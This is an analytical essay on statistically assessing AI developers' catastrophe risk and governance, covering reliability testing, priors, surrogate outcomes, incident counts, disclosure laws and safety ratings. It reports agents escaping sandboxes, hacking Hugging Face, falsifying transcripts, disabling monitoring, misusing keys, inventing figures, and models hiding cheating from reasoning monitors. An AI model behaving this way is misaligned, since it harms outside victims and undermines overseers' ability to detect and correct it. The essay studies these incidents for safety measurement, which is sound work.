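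Distinguishing a 1% annual risk of catastrophe from a 0.5% risk would take about 1,800 years with two developers that have guardian bodies and three that do not. After four years, a researcher would have an 85% chance of finding no catastrophe in either group.

The first catastrophe would also be weak evidence about whether guardian bodies reduce risk. If they made no difference, there would be a 40% chance of it happening at Anthropic or OpenAI, the two developers that have them. If they halved the risk, the chance would be 25%. A catastrophe at either company would therefore favour "no difference" over "half the risk" by only 1.6 to 1. The first six catastrophes would all have to happen at the other three companies before the probability of such a pattern arising by chance fell below 5%.

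All these figures depend on the assumptions that rates are constant, events are independent, every event is detected, and the two groups differ only in governance structure. The last assumption is certainly false for five companies with different founders, products and cultures.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers met the same limit decades ago, when they wanted to use computers to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

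Butler and Finelli at NASA used "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour and thought that no practical amount of testing could establish such rates. One catastrophe per 1,000 company-years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just above that range. By aviation standards, this is not a very demanding target for a company whose failures could kill thousands of people.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), however, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for programs that run rarely but are quick to test. If a program received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could check it against Butler and Finelli's aviation requirement in about 16 months. Engineers might be able to speed up testing of a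 filter that blocks dangerous requests in the same way, because they can run it on millions of stored requests, but nobody can do this with a board's decisions.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the company would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet, for an 80% chance of showing that they were safer.

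Unlike someone comparing AI developers, the car company can add cars to its fleet and has an existing death rate to compare them with. If we knew that the rate without a guardian body was 1%, we would need only about 1,600 company-years from developers with guardian bodies to detect a halving, and none from developers without them. But Kalra and Paddock point out that even the human death rate changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They call their results optimistic because treating the human rate as uncertain would require even more driving.

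### Changing models and shared causes

AI developers replace their models within months, whereas a driverless car's software changes over years. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the UK institute's hardest simulated network, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in every completed run. Years without a catastrophe from models that could not carry out a serious attack are therefore weak evidence of how risky a more capable model is.

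*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a milder version of this problem. Whenever programmers fix a fault, they may introduce a new one, and the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. The only way to become confident in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without a failure. A new AI model is a much bigger change than a repair. If we count only current models, and each of the five developers has used its own for six months, the record covers 2.5 company-years. That long without a catastrophe rules out only yearly probabilities of catastrophe above about 70%.

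That is too pessimistic if successive models have much in common. A compromise is to assume that the risk grows in a known way, such as doubling every year. The same 20 clean company-years are then consistent with a rate of up to 0.32 per company-year in the most recent year, about twice the limit under a constant rate. Next year's rate could be double that. But the doubling is a guess, and the clean record cannot confirm it. Butler and Finelli noted that testers would need even more data for a changing failure rate than for a constant one, because they would have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

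Failures at different companies may also share a cause. Developers use similar training methods, buy chips from the same suppliers and face the same attackers, who can try a technique that worked on one model against the others. In the extreme case where every catastrophic weakness affects all five developers at once, four years of operation provide four independent trials instead of 20, and the upper limit rises from 15% to 75% per year.

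In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson tested whether separate software teams make separate mistakes. They ran 27 independently written versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are harder than others, so teams tend to fail on the same ones even if they never communicate. AI developers may well share failures in the same way, since they all seem to find it hard to stop a model from exploiting its tests.

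Dependence between failures can stay hidden for a very long time. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions of a program that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, testers would still have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure in 100 years. In that case, they would probably conclude that the versions were independent and underestimate the risk of joint failure by a factor of about 1,000.

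### Bayesian priors

A Bayesian analyst can estimate the rate of catastrophes without having seen one. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believed about the rate before seeing the record, and then updates it. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, a convenient prior is a gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, whose average is *a*/*b*. After *n* company-years without a catastrophe, the average falls to *a*/(*b* + *n*). The prior is therefore equivalent to having already seen *a* catastrophes in *b* company-years.

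Suppose two analysts both use *a* = 1. A pessimist with *b* = 10 starts from an average rate of 10%, and 20 clean company-years lower it to 3.3%. An optimist with *b* = 1,000 starts from 0.1% and ends at 0.098%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of 34, and the optimist would need 1,000 clean company-years to halve the initial estimate.

Starting from ignorance does not help. Littlewood and Strigini derive that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for a time *t₀* without failure has a *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*) chance of surviving a further time *t*. The chance of surviving as long again is therefore always one half. Applied to 20 company-years without a catastrophe, the formula implies an even chance of a catastrophe at one of the five developers in the next four years. Few people would accept that forecast as a finding, and it comes almost entirely from how the formula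 represents ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a feasible amount of testing can assure people of a very low failure rate only if they essentially believe in it beforehand, and that such a belief needs a scientific basis.

Priors also make it hard to compare governance structures. If the pessimist uses the same prior for both groups, the two developers with guardian bodies, which have eight clean company-years, get an average risk of 5.6%, while the other three, which have twelve, get 4.5%. The developers with guardian bodies look more dangerous only because there are fewer of them. An analyst who started out believing that guardian bodies halve the risk would find them safer, and the clean record would be little evidence against either conclusion.

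A good reputation works much like a prior. A developer might argue that its safety process has worked for every model so far and will therefore work for the next. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts from ignorance and has seen *n* successes in *n* attempts should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases this is 92%, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure on the next. Even this estimate assumes that the next model is a trial of the same kind as the last ten.

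### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Clean records are especially doubtful evidence about the worst catastrophes, because nobody would be left to record one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this biases estimates of natural risks such as asteroid impacts. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions for observers to exist, not to the company.) Observers can only look back on a history that allowed them to survive, so they will see fewer extinction-level events in their past than the true rate would suggest. If so, surviving the first years of advanced AI should not reassure people about the risk.

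The philosopher Teruji Thomas replied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias, because survival is itself evidence. Suppose someone thinks the risk of human extinction per company-year is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The chance of surviving 20 company-years is 12% at the higher risk and 82% at the lower. If they count survival as evidence, the probability they give the higher risk falls from 50% to 13%. Thomas seems right, because survival is more likely when the risk is low, even though we could not have observed our own extinction.

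The dispute matters little for comparing developers. A catastrophe that kills a few thousand people or does $1 billion of damage leaves plenty of people alive to observe it, so the absence of such events is ordinary evidence, though it covers only 20 company-years.

### Extrapolating from tests to rare behaviour

A developer can run its model many more times, even though it cannot add more companies to the comparison. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict failures that a small test would miss but that would appear among the billions of queries people send to a released model.

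Recording only whether a model passes or fails loses information, because a model may refuse a dangerous request the first time and answer it on the ten-thousandth attempt. The researchers instead measured the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour, and how the highest of these probabilities grew as they took more queries. Suppose the most effective of 100 queries works once in 10⁸ attempts and the most effective of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the best of 10,000 should work once in 100 attempts and the best of 100,000 once in ten. A developer that tried each of its 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

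This invented example follows the pattern that Jones and colleagues found. They fitted a straight line to transformed values for the ten most effective test queries and extended it. To check the forecasts, they generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the most effective of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over a wider range of test sizes. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any useful answer. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most effective query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

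The method works only if the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries people will send after release. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt their requests to the model. Modelling the test queries on real use, as OpenAI did when it simulated internal coding tasks, reduces the mismatch, but only if the model does not detect the simulation.

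The pattern must also continue far beyond the data. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would require a factor of a million. They expect this to work because the line extends only slightly further on a logarithmic scale. Butler and Finelli would have objected that a model accurate for moderately rare failures may not be accurate for extremely rare ones, and that nobody can run the experiment to find out. This objection has some force, but Jones and colleagues can at least test their line over a thousandfold range, and a developer could keep checking it as real queries came in.

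The size of the errors matters more for comparing developers, because a forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten cannot reliably distinguish two companies whose risks differ by a factor of two. The forecast also covers only the model's harmful answers. We cannot estimate from any sample of queries how likely such an answer is to get past the filters, reach someone who can use it and lead to deaths.

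### Risk models built on expert judgement

Safety engineers in nuclear power and aviation estimate the chance of an accident they have never seen by breaking it into steps and estimating the probability of each. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) cite two proposals to adapt such methods to AI (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025; Campos and colleagues, 2025). They add that established risk techniques have so far had only limited use in frontier AI, and that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus.

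In an invented example of such a model, experts believe that ten capable groups a year will try to use a developer's AI to make a biological weapon. They expect 20% of the groups to get past the safeguards, 5% of those to produce a working weapon and 20% of the resulting attacks to kill more than 50 people. Multiplying these numbers gives 0.02 catastrophes a year. If each of the four numbers could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of nine, which gives a range from about 0.002 to 0.18 catastrophes a year. The range is wider still if the experts share a bias, perhaps because they all read the same optimistic report.

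Such a calculation also assumes that the experts have thought of every important path to a catastrophe. Littlewood and Strigini suggest assigning a probability to an analysis resting on false assumptions. Suppose a model's estimate of the yearly risk is 0.01%, but there is a 10% chance that the model omits something important and the true risk is 2%. The overall risk is then about 0.21%, roughly 20 times the model's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

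In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) notes that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are improbable enough for a system to operate are often wrong, even where nobody acted in bad faith. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear regulators dealt with this through guidance that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence looked. Plants therefore needed separate safety mechanisms as well. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to credit any single safeguard with more than a fixed level of reliability.

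In these models, experts supply the effect of a governance structure as an input. If they believe that a guardian body reduces the share of groups that get past the safeguards from 20% to 15%, the model will show a 25% reduction in risk. That percentage doesn't depend on the other three numbers, as long as they are the same under both structures. The reduction is 25% whether there are ten dangerous groups or a thousand. A researcher who could measure how much a guardian body improves the safeguards would therefore learn its relative effect on this path to catastrophe without knowing how likely the catastrophe is.

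## Near misses, incident counts and safety ratings as substitute outcomes

Near misses happen often enough to count, so researchers could use them to learn whether a guardian body makes a difference much sooner than they could from catastrophes. Suppose each developer without a guardian body loses control of its agents 80 times a year, and each developer with one does so 40 times. By the formula used for catastrophes, a researcher would need only about 0.6 company-years in each group to detect the difference, compared with 4,700 to distinguish a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe from a 0.5% risk. Near misses would then be a substitute outcome, a measurable stand-in for the event people care about.

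### What makes a substitute outcome valid

Medical researchers call substitute outcomes surrogate endpoints, and use them because a trial that waits for patients to die can take many years. A substitute is valid if a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the real outcome. A correlation between the substitute and the real outcome is not enough. For example, people with grey hair are more likely to die in a given year, but dyeing their hair does not lower that risk.

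The statistician Ross Prentice gave a strict version of this condition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Let Z be the treatment, S the substitute and T the real outcome. S must predict T, and it must also account for the treatment's whole effect, so that

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

For AI developers, this means that two companies with the same near misses must be equally likely to cause a catastrophe, whatever bodies oversee their boards. Medical researchers often settle for a weaker test, checking across many past trials whether treatments that improved the substitute also improved survival. Nobody can apply either test to AI, because there are no catastrophes to compare with the near misses. The case for a substitute must therefore rest on an argument about how a near miss could become a catastrophe.

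Such arguments can be persuasive and wrong. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so they prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed in a preliminary phase, so the treatment worked on the substitute outcome in practically everyone. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that, over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The drugs seem to have caused other, fatal heart rhythms.

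An AI developer could make the same mistake with the monitors that read its models' reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, penalised a model during training when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. After enough of this training, the model stopped writing down the intention but kept cheating. A safety committee that ordered such training would see fewer alerts while the misbehaviour became harder to catch.

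A substitute can also fail because it measures a different hazard. In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, found that the refinery had recorded the lowest injury rate in its history in 2004, about a third of the average for American refineries. That rate consists mostly of accidents like falls and cuts, so measures that lower it, such as handrails and gloves, don't stop a tower from overflowing. Earlier releases of flammable material from the same vent system were a better indicator, and there had been eight serious incidents of this kind since 1994.

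The equivalent for an AI developer would be to track how often its chatbot gives users harmful answers. That rate could fall every quarter while the company's researchers ran agents without filters in a badly sealed test environment. The California Attorney General makes roughly this accusation against OpenAI in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleging that the company puts safeguards in its released models but deliberately omits or removes them while it trains and experiments.

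### How nuclear regulators weigh near misses

Besides counting near misses, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has estimated since 1979 how close each serious event at a reactor came to damaging the core. Analysts in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme treat the failures that occurred as certain, then use a risk model of the plant to calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

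Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. If the other generator fails once in 50 attempts, and staff fail to restore power in time once in ten, the conditional probability of core damage is 1/50 × 1/10, or 2 in 1,000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission classes an event as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

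In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Nobody was hurt, so injury statistics would not include the event. The Commission's analysts put the added probability of core damage at about six in 1,000. The corrosion had been growing for years before workers found it, and even a good method of weighing near misses applies only to those that somebody finds.

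Weighting incidents by their chance of growing into a catastrophe can reverse a comparison between companies. Suppose one AI developer has 20 incidents in a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and another has two, each with a 1 in 100 chance. These chances add up to 0.0002 for the first developer and 0.02 for the second, so the second has 100 times the risk despite having fewer incidents.

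The Commission can do these calculations because many plants have used similar pumps and generators for decades and recorded how often they fail. For an escaped AI agent, analysts would need the probabilities that staff notice it within a day, that someone on duty can shut it down, and that it attacks something like a hospital. Developers could estimate the first two with unannounced drills. The third depends on the model's behaviour, which may change with the next release. Still, the method would distinguish an incident that an engineer stopped from one that ended by luck, because analysts must list the barriers that remained.

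### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the near miss outsiders know most about. OpenAI's models began breaking out of their test environment on 9 July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They exploited an unknown flaw in the service that supplied the environment's software packages, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI later found that its agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms.

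OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the models only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

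A precursor analyst would note that the test environment's isolation failed and that OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm in time. The victim noticed the attack first. It also helped that the agents' goal was limited to their test. The Decoder reports that they were trying to steal its solutions, although the outside investigators later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how its scoring program worked. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could not take credit for the victim's detection of the attack or the agents' limited goal. The conditional probability of a catastrophe may therefore have been much higher than the modest damage suggests, though nobody has published an estimate.

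The table gives the cases for which there is at least a rough account of who noticed and how long disclosure took.

| Incident | Who noticed | Time until the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, according to California's complaint | 12 days from the first escape |
| An unreleased OpenAI model posts test results on GitHub against instructions | Apparently OpenAI | At least 10 weeks |
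| OpenAI agents write about 18,000 posts on a dormant German wiki | OpenAI's leaders knew; outside researchers also found it | Weeks after its leaders knew |
| An OpenAI model uploads a file in order to cite it, October 2025 | OpenAI | About 11 months |
| OpenAI agents share files through a public website, April 2026 | OpenAI | About 5 months |
| Claude gains unauthorised access during an evaluation, January 2026 | Anthropic, while gathering material for METR | At least 7 months, since Anthropic noticed only in August |
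| Meta's AI systems break into systems they should not have entered | Meta | Months |

The GitHub case comes from Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. OpenAI had praised the same model's mathematical ability two months before disclosing the misbehaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before it became public. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment* links the disclosure to four outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as an example of misalignment like others it had shared, while Hugging Face had gone through its usual response to a security breach.

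OpenAI disclosed the two file-sharing cases on 16 September 2026, along with four others. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of them to October 2025, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed the behaviour in all six reports within the past six months. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed the October case months after it happened. The Indian Express article adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months late, so OpenAI is not the only developer to disclose slowly.

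An incident count gives the six cases equal weight, though they vary greatly in seriousness. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that searched for exposed access keys, used them without permission to look for a company's earnings, and invented the figures when it could not find them. In another case, a user asked for the source of an answer about lake sizes, and the model uploaded its own file to the internet so it could cite it.

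### California's allegation of more than 80 losses of control

California's complaint against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleges that the company admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had discovered. The incidents described in the complaint include intrusions into foreign government databases containing health information, and an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

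No court has ruled on these allegations. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80 are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The introduction to the complaint does not define "lost control", so the figure may include minor episodes. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards and its new reporting framework, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

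The two sides disagree most about openness. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI may not know the full number. According to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, the company has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and expects to spend months reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. The count will probably rise as the review proceeds, even if there are no new incidents.

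### METR's 44 cases

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the broadest public collection, covers several companies and describes 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Eighteen cases came from METR's own capability evaluations, two came anonymously from companies in its Frontier Risk Report pilot, and 24 came from public documents.

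Of those 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. None came from Google or Meta, although both took part in the pilot and The Decoder reports that METR documented incidents across all the major companies. Anthropic probably has the most public cases because its system cards describe individual incidents in enough detail for METR to include them, but a ranking based on those cases would put it last for safety. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

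METR's sample of its own evaluations was selective too. It judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and included the 18 it considered most interesting after a quick review. The 44 cases are therefore useful as examples of what agents do, but not for estimating how often they do it.

The severity scale is the most valuable part of the collection. METR grades each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection), with four tiers for each. The tiers depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, from none beyond the task's ordinary bounds to an active human investigation. Like a precursor analysis, the scale gives more weight to incidents that would have defeated more barriers. Twenty-five cases involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a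 user even on a closer look.

Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the cases within each tier. Seven of the cases were about Opus 4.7 itself, so METR relied on the model to help grade its own misbehaviour. Human graders could check for bias by scoring those seven without knowing which model was involved.

No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence in any of the 44 cases, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That conclusion now looks less reassuring. According to the lawsuit, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI said in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

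### Why the safer company can report more incidents

Unequal detection rates distort incident counts, as they do audit findings. Suppose a careful developer has 40 incidents in a year and detects 80% of them, while a careless one has 100 and detects 20%. If both publish everything they detect, the careful developer reports 32 incidents and the careless one reports 20. Anyone comparing the reports would conclude that the careless developer was safer, although it had two and a half times as many incidents.

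The number of published incidents is *N* × *d* × *r*, where *N* is the number that happened, *d* is the share the company detects and *r* is the share of those it publishes. A guardian body might change all three. If it halved the careless developer's incidents to 50 and got the company to detect 80% of them, with every detected incident published, the published count would double from 20 to 40. If it instead encouraged managers to keep incidents confidential, the count would fall with no improvement in safety. Incident counts therefore fail Prentice's condition, because a governance structure can change the count without changing the risk.

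A researcher who knew the detection rate could estimate the total number of incidents by dividing the number detected by that rate. To measure the rate, the developer could plant fake incidents, such as an agent scripted to contact a forbidden server, and count how many its monitors and staff catch. If they caught two of ten, the estimated detection rate would be 20%, and 20 detected incidents would imply about 100 real ones. But with only ten planted incidents, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 56%, so there could be anywhere from about 36 to 800 real incidents. A useful correction would take hundreds of planted incidents that are as hard to notice as real ones.

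Comparing two separate searches is another way to estimate how many incidents both missed. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. Suppose OpenAI knows of 80 incidents, outside researchers independently find ten, and eight of those ten are already on OpenAI's list. The company's search then seems to have found 80% of incidents, so the total would be about 100. If only two of the ten were on the list, the estimate would be 400. These overlaps are invented, but California could calculate the real one if it obtained OpenAI's list. The estimate would probably be too low, because incidents that are easy for one searcher to find are usually easy for the other. It would also cover only incidents that left traces outside the company.

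Incident counts from public databases that rely on news coverage also depend as much on what newspapers choose to report as on how safe developers are. For example, OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, combines several incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Denominators and severity

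Even a complete count means little without a denominator. Eighty losses of control would be alarming in 1,000 test runs and less so in a billion. When Anthropic searched its own records, the choice of denominator changed the incident rate by a factor of more than 2,500, although the company's conduct was the same. The first search found three serious incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. After a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, the total was four, or one in 120 million.

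The most informative denominator is the number of opportunities for the failure. For an escape, this would be the number of runs in which an agent had tools, a hard task and a possible route to the internet. Developers should also report the hours of agent work, since a run may last a minute or several days, and how many runs somebody searched for incidents, because incidents in unsearched runs go undetected. Counting by company-years, the natural unit for catastrophes, gives a developer with a million agents the same weight as one with a hundred.

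Researchers also need a rule for what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident, about 700 (one for each agent that took part) or 17,600 (one for each action). The same problem arises with OpenAI's first September report, which covers 27 instances of a model editing the summaries it used to continue its work. It makes sense to count by common cause, because treating the 700 agents as independent failures would greatly overstate how much researchers had learned.

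A severity scale should record what the agent could have done next as well as the harm it did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk to include the risk of a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. All the known incidents of 2026 fall far below that threshold, so a scale based on harm alone would put almost all of them in the bottom category. A better scale would also record which safeguards failed, how long the agent operated before anyone noticed, whether a person or chance stopped it, and whether it reached systems outside the company.

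### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as injury or death after a loss of control. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

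The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their transcripts, so a lawyer could argue that the attack fits the fourth category, but OpenAI could dispute whether it shows a large enough increase in risk. Transformer reports that Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law, thought the attack did not seem reportable under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. If he is right, these laws would produce almost no data on near misses, since few near misses will be more serious than this one.

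SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. According to Transformer, an earlier version of the bill would have made these summaries public, but companies opposed the requirement and legislators dropped it. A single AI Science Advisor now reviews the summaries, and the law sets no minimum for what they contain. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents. The report will help readers follow the industry as a whole, but they won't be able to use it to compare companies with different governance structures.

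Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice accept shorter deadlines. The Next Web reports that they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Their reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public. The posts on the German wiki don't fit cleanly into either category, so the code has the same gap as the American laws when an agent acts outside its instructions without causing measurable harm.

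OpenAI has tried to fill this gap voluntarily. Under the framework it published in September, any employee can flag possible misalignment, and safety staff assign the case to one of three tracks. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* gives the targets as six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and these can include serious incidents. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have been on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

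OpenAI also decides which cases to publish, and it warns that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. It could make the reports much more useful by adding quarterly totals of the cases it flagged, investigated and published, and of the agent runs it searched. Readers could then see any sudden drop in the share of cases it published.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

Ratings avoid the problem of undetected incidents because they score documents and practices instead. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that 12 developers had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management. They adapted 65 weighted criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.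 They scored every developer on every criterion and published all 780 scores with supporting quotations and their reasoning, so a developer can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any developer had made on each criterion would have scored 54%. Scores were especially low on some basic elements. Every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most got close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

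Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, that they checked whether commitments were present but not how good they were, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. The first limitation is the most serious for a substitute outcome. A developer could raise its score from 18% to 54% by copying the best paragraphs from its rivals' frameworks, without changing any safeguards. As in CAST, the treatment would improve the substitute without improving the real outcome. Conversely, a company could have excellent safeguards that it never wrote down.

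According to the paper, current frameworks work better as tools for companies to improve their own risk management than as a way for outsiders to hold them to account. It also reports that some commitments weakened between versions without clear justification. A researcher could study governance by comparing how often companies with and without guardian bodies weakened their commitments, although 12 companies would provide few cases.

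### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than written frameworks. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in six domains, including current harms, information sharing and preparation for existential risks. The institute collects public evidence and companies' survey answers, and a panel of outside experts uses them to assign letter grades. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D.

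Google DeepMind has objected that the index does not reflect all of its safety work. This is a reasonable complaint about any rating based on public evidence, though a company can answer it by publishing more. The institute also campaigns on AI, and organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Stelling and colleagues make the more technical criticism that most ratings lack an explicit connection to established risk management in other high-risk industries. Their own criteria have that connection, but nobody has shown that aviation's practices prevent AI accidents.

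Neither rating has been shown to predict whether a developer will later have fewer or less severe incidents. The ratings of December 2025 came before the incidents of 2026, so the two could in principle be compared. But a simple count of incidents would not be a fair test. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest grades in the index and account for most of the publicly known incidents, but they also build some of the most capable agents and have disclosed many cases, and OpenAI has faced an unusual amount of outside scrutiny. For a fair test, all the rated companies would need to search a similar share of their agents' runs and publish the results.

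### The circularity of testing governance with a governance score

If developers with guardian bodies score higher on the AI Safety Index, that may not show that guardian bodies make developers safer, because the index includes an indicator on company structure. Its entry on Anthropic describes an "uncommon governance structure" designed to handle extreme events with humanity's interests in mind, while Meta's entry is "For-profit company". If reviewers give credit for the structure, the higher scores partly reflect the presence of a guardian body rather than its effect on safety.

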